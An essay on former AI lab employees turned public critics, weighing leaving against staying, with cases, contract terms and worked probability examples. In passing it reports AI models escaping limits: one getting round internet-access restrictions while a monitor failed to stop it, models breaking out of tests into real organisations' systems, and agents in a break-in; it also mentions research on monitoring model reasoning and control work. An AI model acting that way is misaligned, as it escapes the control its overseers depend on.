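# Former AI lab employees as public critics, and whether leaving moves labs more than staying

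## Who leaves the labs to criticise them, and how that could change a lab

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. Since 2024 a growing number of people have left these companies and then criticised them in public, through open letters, press interviews, court filings, testimony and published forecasts. Many of them complain that the labs are building dangerous systems faster than anyone can make them safe. Some colleagues who share that worry have stayed because they believe an employee can change more than an outsider can. Part of this disagreement is about conscience, which no evidence will settle. The rest is a factual question about how much the people who left influenced the changes labs made.

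### What staff know, and what they own

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). A central complaint was that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how large the various risks are. The letter also said that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

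David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the writing of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to 24 Chasa's *Служител на OpenAI напусна и призова за защити като в АЕЦ*, a Bulgarian news report. The framework is OpenAI's published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. When Robinson left in 2026, he described a model in training that had got round its limits on internet access. He said a monitoring system alerted staff but did not halt the model automatically, as it should have done. Someone with his job can compare a published safety report with the work behind it, which very few outsiders can do.

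Staff also know which warnings management has already heard. Some OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and took them to senior leaders and the board, according to five people cited in The Indian Express article *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. The five said that anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann responded that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

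The facts that labs guard most closely are duller. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) lists them as the lineage of a lab's base models, their perplexity losses (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) and how quickly those losses are improving. Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, so he was in a position to know. Together, these facts would give an outsider some idea of how fast a lab is moving.

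Equity gives staff a financial reason to stay at a lab. Part of their pay comes as shares that vest, or become theirs, only after a set period of work. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, reportedly left two months before his stock would have begun to vest, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and nearly all of its 5,300 employees are now millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. But Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that the sale made "hundreds" of millionaires. Even if the lower figure is right, many employees have a lot to lose.

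Unvested shares give employees a reason to stay. Vested equity, which employees have already earned, gives them a stake in the company's success even after they leave. If the contract lets the company take back vested equity or other earned pay (a clawback), the company can also use that threat to influence what former employees say.

### Who counts as a former-employee critic

A former-employee critic is someone who has left a frontier lab and publicly criticises it, or the industry, drawing on what they learned there. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024 and said he resigned after losing confidence in the company, is one example. Most people who leave do not become critics, and even a dramatic exit may involve no criticism. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had joined the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. But when Sutskever left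 in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build an AI "both safe and beneficial", as Hetzner reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (2024), so judging by that statement he is not a former-employee critic.

People who join another lab are also a separate case. Coxon went from OpenAI to Anthropic and became known as a critic only after leaving Anthropic. A dismissal doesn't count as a protest either, whatever the person says afterwards. Hetzner's account of the 2024 departures, for example, includes Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly fired for leaking information.

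Founders of rival labs are the hardest to classify as critics. Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research before he left to start Anthropic, a move that Afifi-Sabet (2026) dates to 2021 in *Either you betray your values, or you become irrelevant*. He and his co-founders left because they thought OpenAI gave safety too little weight, according to a Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*. Their motive resembles a critic's, but a competitor can also take customers and staff from the old employer, and it profits when the old employer looks bad. It may also speed up what its founders feared, as Zarkesh believes Anthropic has done by pushing the frontier and putting competitive pressure on OpenAI and Google. Any effect Anthropic has had on OpenAI is therefore poor evidence of what public criticism can do.

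Public departures since 2020 include the following, with two entries for people who fall outside the definition.

- 2020–21: Dario Amodei and several colleagues leave OpenAI and found Anthropic.
- Early 2024: William Saunders leaves OpenAI.
- April 2024: Daniel Kokotajlo leaves OpenAI.
- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, leave within hours of each other.
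- By June 2024: Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, formerly of OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, sign the Right to Warn letter.
- February 2026: safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resign publicly within a week, as Barrett reported in *AI safety shake-up* (2026).
- April 2026: Will DePue resigns from OpenAI; he has written that AI leaders put speed before security.
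- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic.
- October 2026: David Robinson explains in The Atlantic why he quit OpenAI, the subject of Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).
- December 2026: Shaya Zarkesh, about three months after leaving Anthropic, addresses an open letter to his former colleagues.

Anthropic became a target of public criticism late. Nolan noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) that most of the earlier criticism was aimed at OpenAI.

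### What a leaver may say

Two kinds of contract limit what former employees can say. A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even when the criticism uses only public information. A former engineer who publishes an unreleased model's test results without comment breaks only a non-disclosure agreement, while one who calls a plan in the lab's press release reckless breaks only a non-disparagement agreement.

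Companies have an obvious reason for confidentiality terms, since rivals would pay well for their secrets. The Right to Warn signatories accepted the protection of trade secrets but asked the labs to give up non-disparagement terms where the criticism concerned risk. They also asked the labs not to punish critics through equity they had already earned, which was the issue in the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. They objected to broad confidentiality terms because these let staff raise a concern only with the company that might be failing to address it. They considered whistleblower protection, the law that forbids punishing people for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, insufficient because it mostly covers illegal acts and many of the risks they had in mind broke no law. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

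### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, supplied the usual terms for the choice between leaving and staying. Members of a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or object in order to change it, which he called voice. Inside a lab, voice means arguing, refusing to do a piece of work, signing collective letters or threatening to resign.

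Hirschman argued that voice, or objecting from within, gains force from a credible threat of exit. Suppose a senior researcher wants a safety test run before a launch. If she resigns, the lab loses her work and she loses her salary and unvested shares. Management therefore has a reason to offer her something to stay, but only if it believes she would leave. A standing offer from a rival makes her threat more believable, while a large block of unvested stock makes it less believable because management knows how much she would lose. She can carry out the threat only once, and afterwards she is no longer in the meetings. Hirschman also observed that the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which removes the people who would have objected most effectively.

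Hirschman's theory also covers people who resign and then criticise an organisation publicly, which he would class as exit followed by voice from outside. Some organisations produce things that affect everyone, including people who have left, so a member who objects has a reason to resign in protest and keep fighting from outside. An employee who thinks a lab's models could cause a worldwide catastrophe is in that position.

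A resignation can also prompt employees who stay to speak out. When Coxon resigned, two Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of what he had said, Nolan reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. Both kept their jobs, at least at the time, so the line between those who leave and those who stay is less clear than Hirschman's terms "exit" and "voice" suggest.

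### How a critic could move a lab

Former employees no longer have a say in a lab's decisions, so they can influence it only through people it still depends on.

Former employees can change a lab most quickly by embarrassing it. Coxon's resignation drew public attention to AI safety, as Perrigo wrote in *The AI Tipping Point* (2026), and a lab that has advertised its own caution has more to lose from such attention. Critics are also more persuasive if they gave up a lot of money to leave. This is a costly signal, because someone who didn't mean the criticism would not have accepted the loss. Coxon gave up his Anthropic stock by leaving early, but he kept his OpenAI shares, and an interviewer at Stanford later pressed him on whether that undermined his credibility. Attention only creates an opportunity for change, since a company can wait for bad press to pass.

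Recruitment and retention may put more pressure on labs, because labs compete for a small number of researchers. Amodei says he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice decided them. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice "almost without fail", as Sukheja reported in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. This is plausible, but Amodei is describing his own company's good influence, and he calls the practice only "X" in the remarks Sukheja quotes, so nobody can check the claim. The approach also depends on candidates who have another offer. A critic outside the lab would have to make recruits hesitate or former colleagues consider leaving, despite the lab's pay.

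Regulators and courts can compel a lab to produce documents and answer questions, but they have difficulty knowing what to ask for. A former employee can tell them, or can give evidence directly. This route is slow and requires a law that the lab may have broken, whereas the signatories complain that much of the danger comes from legal conduct.

Legislation could remove that obstacle and would bind every lab at once. This appeals to critics because a lab that slows down alone fears losing ground to the others. But legislation depends on politicians, who have other concerns to weigh. Leading American politicians disagreed about the warnings that departing staff and chief executives gave in September 2026. 24 Chasa reported that Barack Obama urged Democrats to draw up a policy on AI risk, while Donald Trump blamed "extremely negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. The White House settled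 that month for a voluntary code with no legal force.

The most diffuse way critics can influence labs is by changing expectations about AI. A critic who persuades officials, investors or other researchers that dangerous systems are near may change how they act, without asking any lab for anything. One tool for this is the scenario forecast, a dated, step-by-step account of how AI might develop, which readers can check against events. This influence is hard to trace, and people other than dissidents already feared extinction from AI. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent. The answer was 10 percent when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI, which Nolan noted is close to Hubinger's figure.

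### Four questions for every case

Labs often change their policies and people often resign, so some changes will follow resignations by chance. The same four questions therefore apply to each case of apparent influence.

1. Did the critics ask for this change?
2. Did it follow their action?
3. Do documents or participants credit them?
4. What else pushed the same way?

Dates alone can mislead about whether a critic changed a lab's decision. IT之家 dates Amodei's announcement that Anthropic would slow parts of its next model's development to 2 December 2026, one day after Zarkesh's letter. But the letter already credits Anthropic with delaying its next big training run, so it cannot have prompted that delay. Participants' accounts of who influenced a decision are better evidence. Labs and critics may each want credit for a concession, so these accounts are most reliable when the person giving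 credit gains nothing by it.

The most common difficulty is that a change at a lab may have other causes. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic later took steps to pause training, which Nolan described as partly a response to the mounting concern. But both companies were also investigating models that had broken out of tests and into the systems of real organisations, which would have been a reason to pause even without the letter.

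## The case for leaving and speaking out

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo explained why he had quit OpenAI and told his former colleagues that he hoped they would keep pushing for transparency from the inside. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints his statement in full. Two years later, in seven posts announcing his resignation from Anthropic, Coxon urged researchers at the labs to "call for different conditions", which they could do without resigning. Both men hold that staff cannot fix some of a lab's problems from inside and that people who have seen those problems should tell the public, but neither demands that every worried employee leave.

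The case for leaving and speaking out has four premises: complaints inside a lab go to the people they criticise, staff adapt to their employer's view, the public lacks the facts it needs to judge for itself, and a warning is more credible when the person giving it has sacrificed pay.

### Who hears a complaint inside a lab

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 expecting the company to invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable. By his account it never did, and people started resigning when they realised this. In 2023, before he left, he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". He told the New York Times, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that Altman claimed to agree but that nothing much changed.

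Jan Leike had a more senior position and a similar experience. He ran OpenAI's alignment work and disagreed with the company's leaders for a long time before reaching a "breaking point", according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Both men could talk to the people in charge, which most employees cannot. But the executives who heard their complaints also had products to ship, and it was those executives who decided whether to act on the complaints.

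The Right to Warn letter extended this argument to AI companies in general. It argues that they have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that specially designed corporate structures would not change this. OpenAI had such a structure, and its board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Altman, in November 2023. He soon returned, and three board members who focused on safety lost their seats. "There was no turning back after that," Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI*.

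Leopold Aschenbrenner says that he, too, went to OpenAI's board, sharing a memo he had written after a major security incident had occurred. The memo warned that the company's secrets were poorly protected against espionage. He says OpenAI gave him an official warning for sharing it, and later told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI's main stated reason for firing him was that he had leaked information. If his account is right, this is the clearest example of a lab punishing someone for using an internal channel. But thezvi, who sympathises with him, points out that it is one side of a dispute.

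David Robinson gave up on OpenAI for a different reason, one that doesn't require bad faith from management. He said he could have stayed and fought for changes to staffing and culture, but his team was so busy developing and testing systems that it had little time for anything larger. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, a Romanian news report that draws on Business Insider, relays this from his essay in The Atlantic. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, about one every three and a half months, so the people who would have had to redesign the process were always working on the next launch. He concluded that labs also need incentives from outside.

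Robinson also criticizes OpenAI's basic method of releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge, which the company calls "iterative deployment." He wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had taken steps to pause training earlier in 2026, so its launch schedule is evidently flexible. But a pause only helps with Robinson's problem if staff use it to change how they work, and he left because he no longer expected them to.

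### How staff come to share the company's view

The second premise is that a few years at a lab affect what employees believe. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the majority at a company and the incentives of its people shape what counts as a reasonable view there. He was therefore not surprised that each lab concludes humanity would be better off if that lab won the race to artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do), since its people have an incentive to think so. He said that he, too, had been slow to act. He had considered leaving OpenAI before the board crisis and "should have just done it", though he thought he had probably done some good there.

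Departures can make this worse. Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. Each doubter who leaves puts the rest in a smaller minority, with fewer colleagues to confirm that their doubts are reasonable. An employee may see this as a reason to leave before her own judgement shifts, though her departure also makes things harder for the doubters who stay.

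Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped how high the stakes were, whereas people at Anthropic understood them well and carried on anyway. In his words, they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. In this account, fear becomes a reason to continue, since the more dangerous the technology is, the more it matters that a careful company builds it. An employee who accepts this reasoning will have trouble finding a point at which to stop, because if a test goes badly, she can tell herself that a rival would have handled it worse.

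The leavers' most interesting argument is that pressure to race forces a company to cut corners, but it is also the hardest to check. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure to make it do so. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Coxon had resigned over concerns that Anthropic and its competitors were not acting responsibly. Those concerns were largely about the decision to race at all.

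Robinson blames temperament in an essay quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. He wrote that humility does not come naturally to people who have succeeded through "extreme confidence", and that their approach to safety starts from optimism about solving problems as they arise.

Coxon's narrower claim, that people can keep their fears and still find reasons to go on building, holds up better than the simple premise that lab staff talk themselves into calm. Evan Hubinger's public estimate of the extinction risk shows that not all of Anthropic's staff have done so. Group pressure also exists outside the company. According to Goldman, several prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, considered the AI safety community's fears overhyped in 2024. Whether or not they were right, a researcher whose friends all expect catastrophe is under social pressure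 too.

### What outsiders cannot see

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" argued that without effective government oversight, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the labs to account. The law gave them little help. Suppose an engineer in 2024 learned that her company was about to release a model before finishing its tests for dangerous capabilities. She could complain to her manager, but her manager already knew. If no law required the tests, the release would be legal, and rules that protect people who report crimes might not protect her.

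Kokotajlo also said there was a "chilling effect" on researchers inside OpenAI publishing work about the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI gave Goldman a general statement that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

A former employee can also tell legislators what a lab used to say in private about regulation. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have put limits on the most powerful models, Kokotajlo and William Saunders wrote to the bill's sponsor that the company's complaints did "not seem in good faith". Kokotajlo said the plan in 2022 had been to study the long-term risks, get voluntary commitments from the labs about dangerous thresholds, and use the results as a template for legislation. He called the opposition "in some sense" a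 betrayal of that plan. Without such an account, a senator's staff would have had difficulty comparing OpenAI's objections with what people at the company had intended two years earlier.

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI when the letter came out, thought the signatories were wrong. He argued that lab employees had always been free to worry about extinction in public, and that lab leaders had even supported this. They were only barred from disclosing confidential information, which he said could be dangerous however good the motive. He has a point about the danger, since a detailed account of a lab's security holes would help a thief. But the arrangement he defends lets staff publish their opinions without the evidence others would need to assess them.

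Resigning only partly closes this gap, because a confidentiality agreement still binds people after they leave. Coxon's thread contains no unpublished test results and describes no internal decisions. Its main inside information is that executives and senior researchers who choose sensible-sounding words for the press express fear in private. Robinson was more specific, describing a model in training that got around its limits on internet access. But people who hear a former employee's warning usually cannot check it and have to decide how far to trust the person giving it, which is why the money matters.

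### What a resignation is worth as evidence

Anyone can say that AI is dangerous, and an executive might say it to make investors think his product is powerful. Coxon responded to that suspicion by saying that, because he had left before his Anthropic shares vested, he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Axios contrasted him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. Kokotajlo went further in one respect, refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement even though he believed he would lose equity he had already earned.

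A costly signal of this kind shows that the person is sincere, but not that they are right. Someone who expects a catastrophe by the end of the decade has little use for shares that pay off afterwards, and Coxon said the financial cost barely entered into his decision, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). Inferring from his sincerity that the danger is grave also requires assuming that insiders are more likely to resign in protest when it is.

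An example with invented numbers shows how much that assumption can affect the result. Suppose 2 percent of a lab's staff would resign in protest if the danger were grave, and 0.2 percent if it were not. An outsider starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance of grave danger, or odds of 1 to 4. Then a particular employee she already had in mind resigns in protest. That is ten times as likely if the danger is grave, so the odds become 10 to 4, and her estimate rises to about 71 percent.

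However, outsiders almost never have a particular employee in mind. They hear about whoever leaves. If the lab employs 3,000 people, the same rates imply about 60 protest resignations if the danger is grave and about 6 if it isn't. At least one is nearly certain in either case, so hearing that somebody has quit in protest should barely change an outsider's estimate of the danger. This is the selection objection, and I know of no answer to it that would let a single resignation by an unnamed employee still count as strong evidence.

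She could learn something from the share of employees who leave. At these rates, 24 or more protest resignations should raise her estimate and 23 or fewer should lower it, so even a dozen, which would make headlines for weeks, should reassure her. Nobody knows the real rates, and that cut-off is far too sharp to use. The arithmetic also treats each resignation as a separate decision, although colleagues talk and one departure can prompt another. Kokotajlo said the 2024 exits from OpenAI were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". He counted roughly 14 departures from a group of 30, which is a large share and the kind of figure this argument depends on. But he could not speak for everyone's reasons, and at least one of the 14, John Schulman, went to work for Anthropic.

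Defenders of leaving publicly make three replies, about the leaver's seniority, the money forfeited and what remaining colleagues say. The table gives examples of the first two, again with invented numbers.

| What the outsider learns | Chance if danger is grave | Chance if it is not | Her 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employee she had in mind resigns | 2% | 0.2% | 71% |
| At least one of 3,000 staff resigns | almost 100% | 99.8% | 20% |
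| At least one of five senior safety staff resigns | 9.6% | 1.0% | 71% |
| At least one of 3,000 resigns and forfeits shares (rates of 1% and 0.01%) | almost 100% | 26% | 49% |

A resignation is stronger evidence of a problem when the person is senior, because few people hold senior posts and one of them would not necessarily have left anyway. It is stronger still if observers had already formed a view of that person. Matias (2026), who knows Robinson and considers him both principled and pragmatic, wrote that people should take notice the day Robinson decides a problem is too endemic to solve from inside. Matias had come close to singling out Robinson in advance as someone whose resignation would matter. The rest of the public should be more careful, because almost anyone who leaves belongs to some small group that sounds important after the fact.

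Forfeiting money makes a resignation stronger evidence of danger if it deters people who would leave for attention or a better job. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that it deters nearly everyone who would resign from a lab where the danger is not grave. That assumption is generous, because some of those people would be sincere pessimists who are wrong, and they would give up their shares too. A lab known for caution may also attract more such pessimists. Coxon moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to The Free Press Journal.

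The best reply is confirmation from people who stay, because they still have jobs and shares to lose. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, responded to Coxon's resignation by putting the risk of extinction at 70 percent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Few people know more about OpenAI's models than its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Financial Express (2026) reported that he had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He wrote this days before Coxon resigned, so he could not have been reacting to the resignation.

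These colleagues confirm some of Coxon's claims better than others. Hubinger backed his account of what people at Anthropic fear but did not accept his verdict on how the company behaves. He agreed that staff earnestly believe AI could kill everyone, and added that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not on track to find one. But he said that the risk from present models was low and that the company was trying its best.

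## The case for staying, and the doubts about both routes

Evan Hubinger shares Coxon's fear that AI could kill everyone, yet he stayed at Anthropic. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang also chose to act on their fears as employees, until OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026. The company and the researchers disagree about why. Balesni wrote that year, as an employee, that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans, and Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (2026).

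### What a job at a lab makes possible

The most obvious advantage of staying is that employees can raise concerns before a model launches. If they hear about a launch a few days ahead, they can ask for another test. Former employees usually learn of it when the public does, and by then a complaint can affect only the next launch.

Staff also do the practical work of making a model safe. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that company safety teams are "probably the biggest force for what actually happens on a technical ...". In his experience, people who can implement ideas are scarcer than good ideas. Anyone who builds a safety feature into Gemini, Google's main AI model, has to work around hundreds of constraints, and changing one thing has unpredictable effects on others. An outside researcher can publish a method, but someone with access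 to the real system has to implement it.

Korbak and Balesni did work of this kind. They led an influential paper on whether people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. One supporter whom Zvi quotes also says they and Wang played central roles in the July staff letter and in the outside investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents. That may give them too much credit, since people are generous about colleagues who have just lost their jobs. But some of this work would have been very hard for a former employee to do.

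Employees who stay also have bargaining power. Wang guessed that the 1,386 people who signed the July letter made up 8 to 10 percent of all frontier lab employees, and no lab could quickly replace a tenth of its staff. But signing a letter is much easier than resigning, so management can't tell from the number how many signers would leave.

The last argument for staying is that if a worried employee leaves, someone less worried will take her place. This is hard to reconcile with the claim about bargaining power. If the lab can replace her quickly, it has little reason to bargain with her, and if it can't, her departure would slow the lab down, which many critics would count as a benefit.

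Both claims can be true if the lab can replace her, but only after a delay. Suppose it would lose six months of her work while it found and trained someone else. It should then be willing to make any concession that would hurt it less than losing that work, such as an extra week of testing before a launch. But it has no reason to give up a model that its revenue depends on to keep her. An employee in this position can influence small decisions but has very little influence over the largest ones, unless many colleagues would leave with her.

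The claim about replacement also depends on the job. A safety researcher can say that her successor would do the job less carefully. Someone whose work makes models more capable can say only that the lab would build them anyway, which suggests that leaving would do no good but doesn't show that staying helps.

Published career advice reflects this difference. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, Mowshowitz told Wiblin that 80,000 Hours' guidance on lab jobs was "very wrong". He opposes working at AI companies except in some safety roles, according to 80,000 Hours' *AGI disagreements and misconceptions*. Wiblin also questioned some lab jobs in *It's time for frontier AI staff to reassess their work*, which 80,000 Hours published in October 2026. He asked all lab staff to check whether their current role was their best opportunity to help, and to move if it wasn't. He thought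 advancing capabilities looked worse than before, and that purely commercial work needed less and less help.

Wiblin also warned staff that they had an "ever-shrinking window" to organise. Many technical staff, including the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, believe labs could hand AI research over to AI systems as early as 2027. Researchers who threaten to quit would have much less leverage over a lab that can do this.

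### Ten people at a careless lab

Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, made the case for staying even at a company that is careless about AI risk. He works at Redwood Research, an independent organisation that studies how to limit the damage an untrustworthy AI could do. He imagined a rushed lab where ten employees take seriously the possibility that its models will pursue goals of their own. The company talks about AI risk now and then but doesn't share their concern.

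In Shlegeris's account, these ten have almost no political capital, and all they can do is make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them. Their safety measures have to use few resources, and he sometimes pictures them with 3 percent of the company's computing power. The measures must also demand very little of anyone else, because the company will drop whatever makes other people's work harder. Within those limits, the ten can collect concrete evidence of danger, make a model less likely to escape, and do research towards a model that people could trust with more of the work. Shlegeris thinks they could reduce the risk substantially if they were very thoughtful. He also wants the many worried people outside the company to design methods that the ten can bring in.

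Shah disagreed in the discussion below the essay. He thought the systems were so complex that almost no useful safety measure would leave everyone else's work untouched. He also doubted that the ten people would get 3 percent of the computing power. Ten people among about 1,000 researchers might expect 1 percent, and he guessed they would get 0.3 percent because the company would value their work less than other projects. He thought that was still enough for useful research, so the budget was not his main worry. He expected ten well-chosen people to achieve something, but ten typical safety researchers to achieve very little. A defender of the essay conceded that at least some of the ten would need unusual political skill.

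Shah's objection is the more persuasive on day-to-day engineering, which he knows at first hand. But he allowed one exception, that the ten could check afterwards what the company's models had been doing internally. These checks would make some people's work harder, though probably not by much. Even a small group could then learn that a model had misbehaved, and that kind of evidence changes what a larger group is willing to do.

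Other commenters thought the ten might never get that far. The company might keep teams from seeing one another's work, or run its most advanced project with a tiny trusted group. It might also decide that people who worry about these risks cause trouble, and stop hiring them. If so, each public resignation could make it harder for the next cautious applicant to get hired.

Someone asked whether this meant fewer safety staff should quit. One commenter who advises people on this decision usually recommends against leaving a company with very few safety staff, depending on the person's skills. The commenter made an exception for Anthropic, because so many people there would try to put reasonable measures in place that one more adds little. By this reasoning, a cautious person adds most at a company with few others like her, where the job is also likely to be most unpleasant. The same commenter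 said that the main reasons people had left included this unpleasantness and the belief that they could do better research elsewhere, and that most had never criticised their old company directly. Another participant remembered around six who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left.

Improving one careless lab is only worthwhile if partial improvements help. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, told Wiblin that they do. He argued that if several responsible companies adopt safety measures, their AI systems could detect and counter rogue ones built by others. If he is wrong, and a single failure anywhere would be enough to cause a catastrophe, then ten people at one lab can reduce the risk from their employer much more than they can reduce the risk to the world.

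### Pay and loyalty

An employee who finds the arguments for staying convincing has good reason to distrust her own judgement, because staying also lets her keep a well-paid job among people she likes.

Loyalty may be harder to notice than pay. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's technical staff have a much greater sense of responsibility than staff at other labs, but in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026) he also describes meeting people there who expect to muddle through because their company is better run than its rivals. Chivers, in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), also reports Coxon's complaint that Anthropic races because it trusts no other lab. This is the argument that an employee should stay because someone worse would replace her, applied to a company and a worse lab. Someone who thinks it a poor excuse for Anthropic should be suspicious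 when she uses it about her own job.

Staff can reply that owning shares hasn't kept them quiet. Hubinger and Balesni published estimates of the danger that a lab's communications department would not have chosen to publicize. This is good evidence that pay doesn't determine what lab employees believe about the risk. It is much weaker evidence that they can judge their own usefulness, since an employee can be frank about the danger and still overestimate how much she is doing to reduce it.

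People who leave have biases too. *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish article from Spider's Web, points out that criticising an employer doesn't make anyone an impartial judge. A critic may misjudge a risk, lack the business context, or object to a choice the company is legally free to make. A former employee may also have shares in a rival. According to Zvi's *AI #195* (2026), Coxon pledged to donate his equity, which gives less reason to suspect a financial motive in his case, but few people will do the same.

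An employee can guard against her own bias by deciding in advance what would make her leave and telling a friend who doesn't work in AI. If the company then does it and she finds a new reason to stay, her judgement may be biased.

### How outside criticism works through people inside

Wiblin thinks leaving and staying are less opposed than they seem, because outside critics get results through the people who remain. In a November 2026 podcast episode about holding AI companies to account, Wiblin gave two reasons why labs respond to criticism. Many people at the companies want to do the right thing, so a good argument may persuade them. The companies also fear that staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent.

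On this account, a journalist or a former employee reveals something, staff read about it and object, and management gives way because it needs to keep them. Without the outsider, staff may never learn the fact or see how bad it looks, but the company can wait for the story to pass if they don't object. Wiblin calls the track record of such pressure "pretty remarkable for the modest amount of effort" behind it. He thinks this pressure will matter more as AI speeds up, because governments often won't have time to act. He discusses one scandal from October 2026 at each of the three leading labs.

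Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft federal law on AI. Under the draft, the federal government could stop a company training a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally took the case to a single court in Washington and proved an imminent risk. Any such order would expire after 45 days. The law would also have barred states from requiring labs to publish their safety plans, get independent evaluations or report incidents. After the draft leaked, critics attacked it fiercely. Zvi, in *AI #191* (2026), thought that Anthropic's first attempts to explain itself made things look worse and that Amodei's later response was better. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better and attributed the problem to communication.

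Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state law. By early November, according to Wiblin, it was offering to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate the existence of kill switches. Critics had won a revision within weeks, but the offer still didn't let states halt the training of a model, which is the power Wiblin cares about most. He asked Anthropic's staff to keep pressing, and expected the policy team would probably listen if they did.

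His OpenAI example is the dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang. He considers the stated reasons weak and probably a pretext, while OpenAI says there was a further breach of trust. The case explains why he thinks labs need watching, but it doesn't show pressure succeeding. If anything, it shows that people inside may lose their jobs.

Google DeepMind best illustrates his argument. On 21 October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries, and that her contract barred her for life from criticising the company. Andreas Kirsch, who had quit earlier that month for similar reasons, posted the clause from his own agreement the same day. Kirsch says that he complained about the clause in a formal disclosure in September and that nothing changed. After Liguori's interview, British staff checked their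 contracts and dozens joined a discussion of the clause on an internal platform, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

On 30 October, nine days after the interview, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google's terms for new hires no longer banned criticism after employment. Existing contracts still had the clause, and staff wanted it deleted from those too, because a promise not to enforce it gives them less protection.

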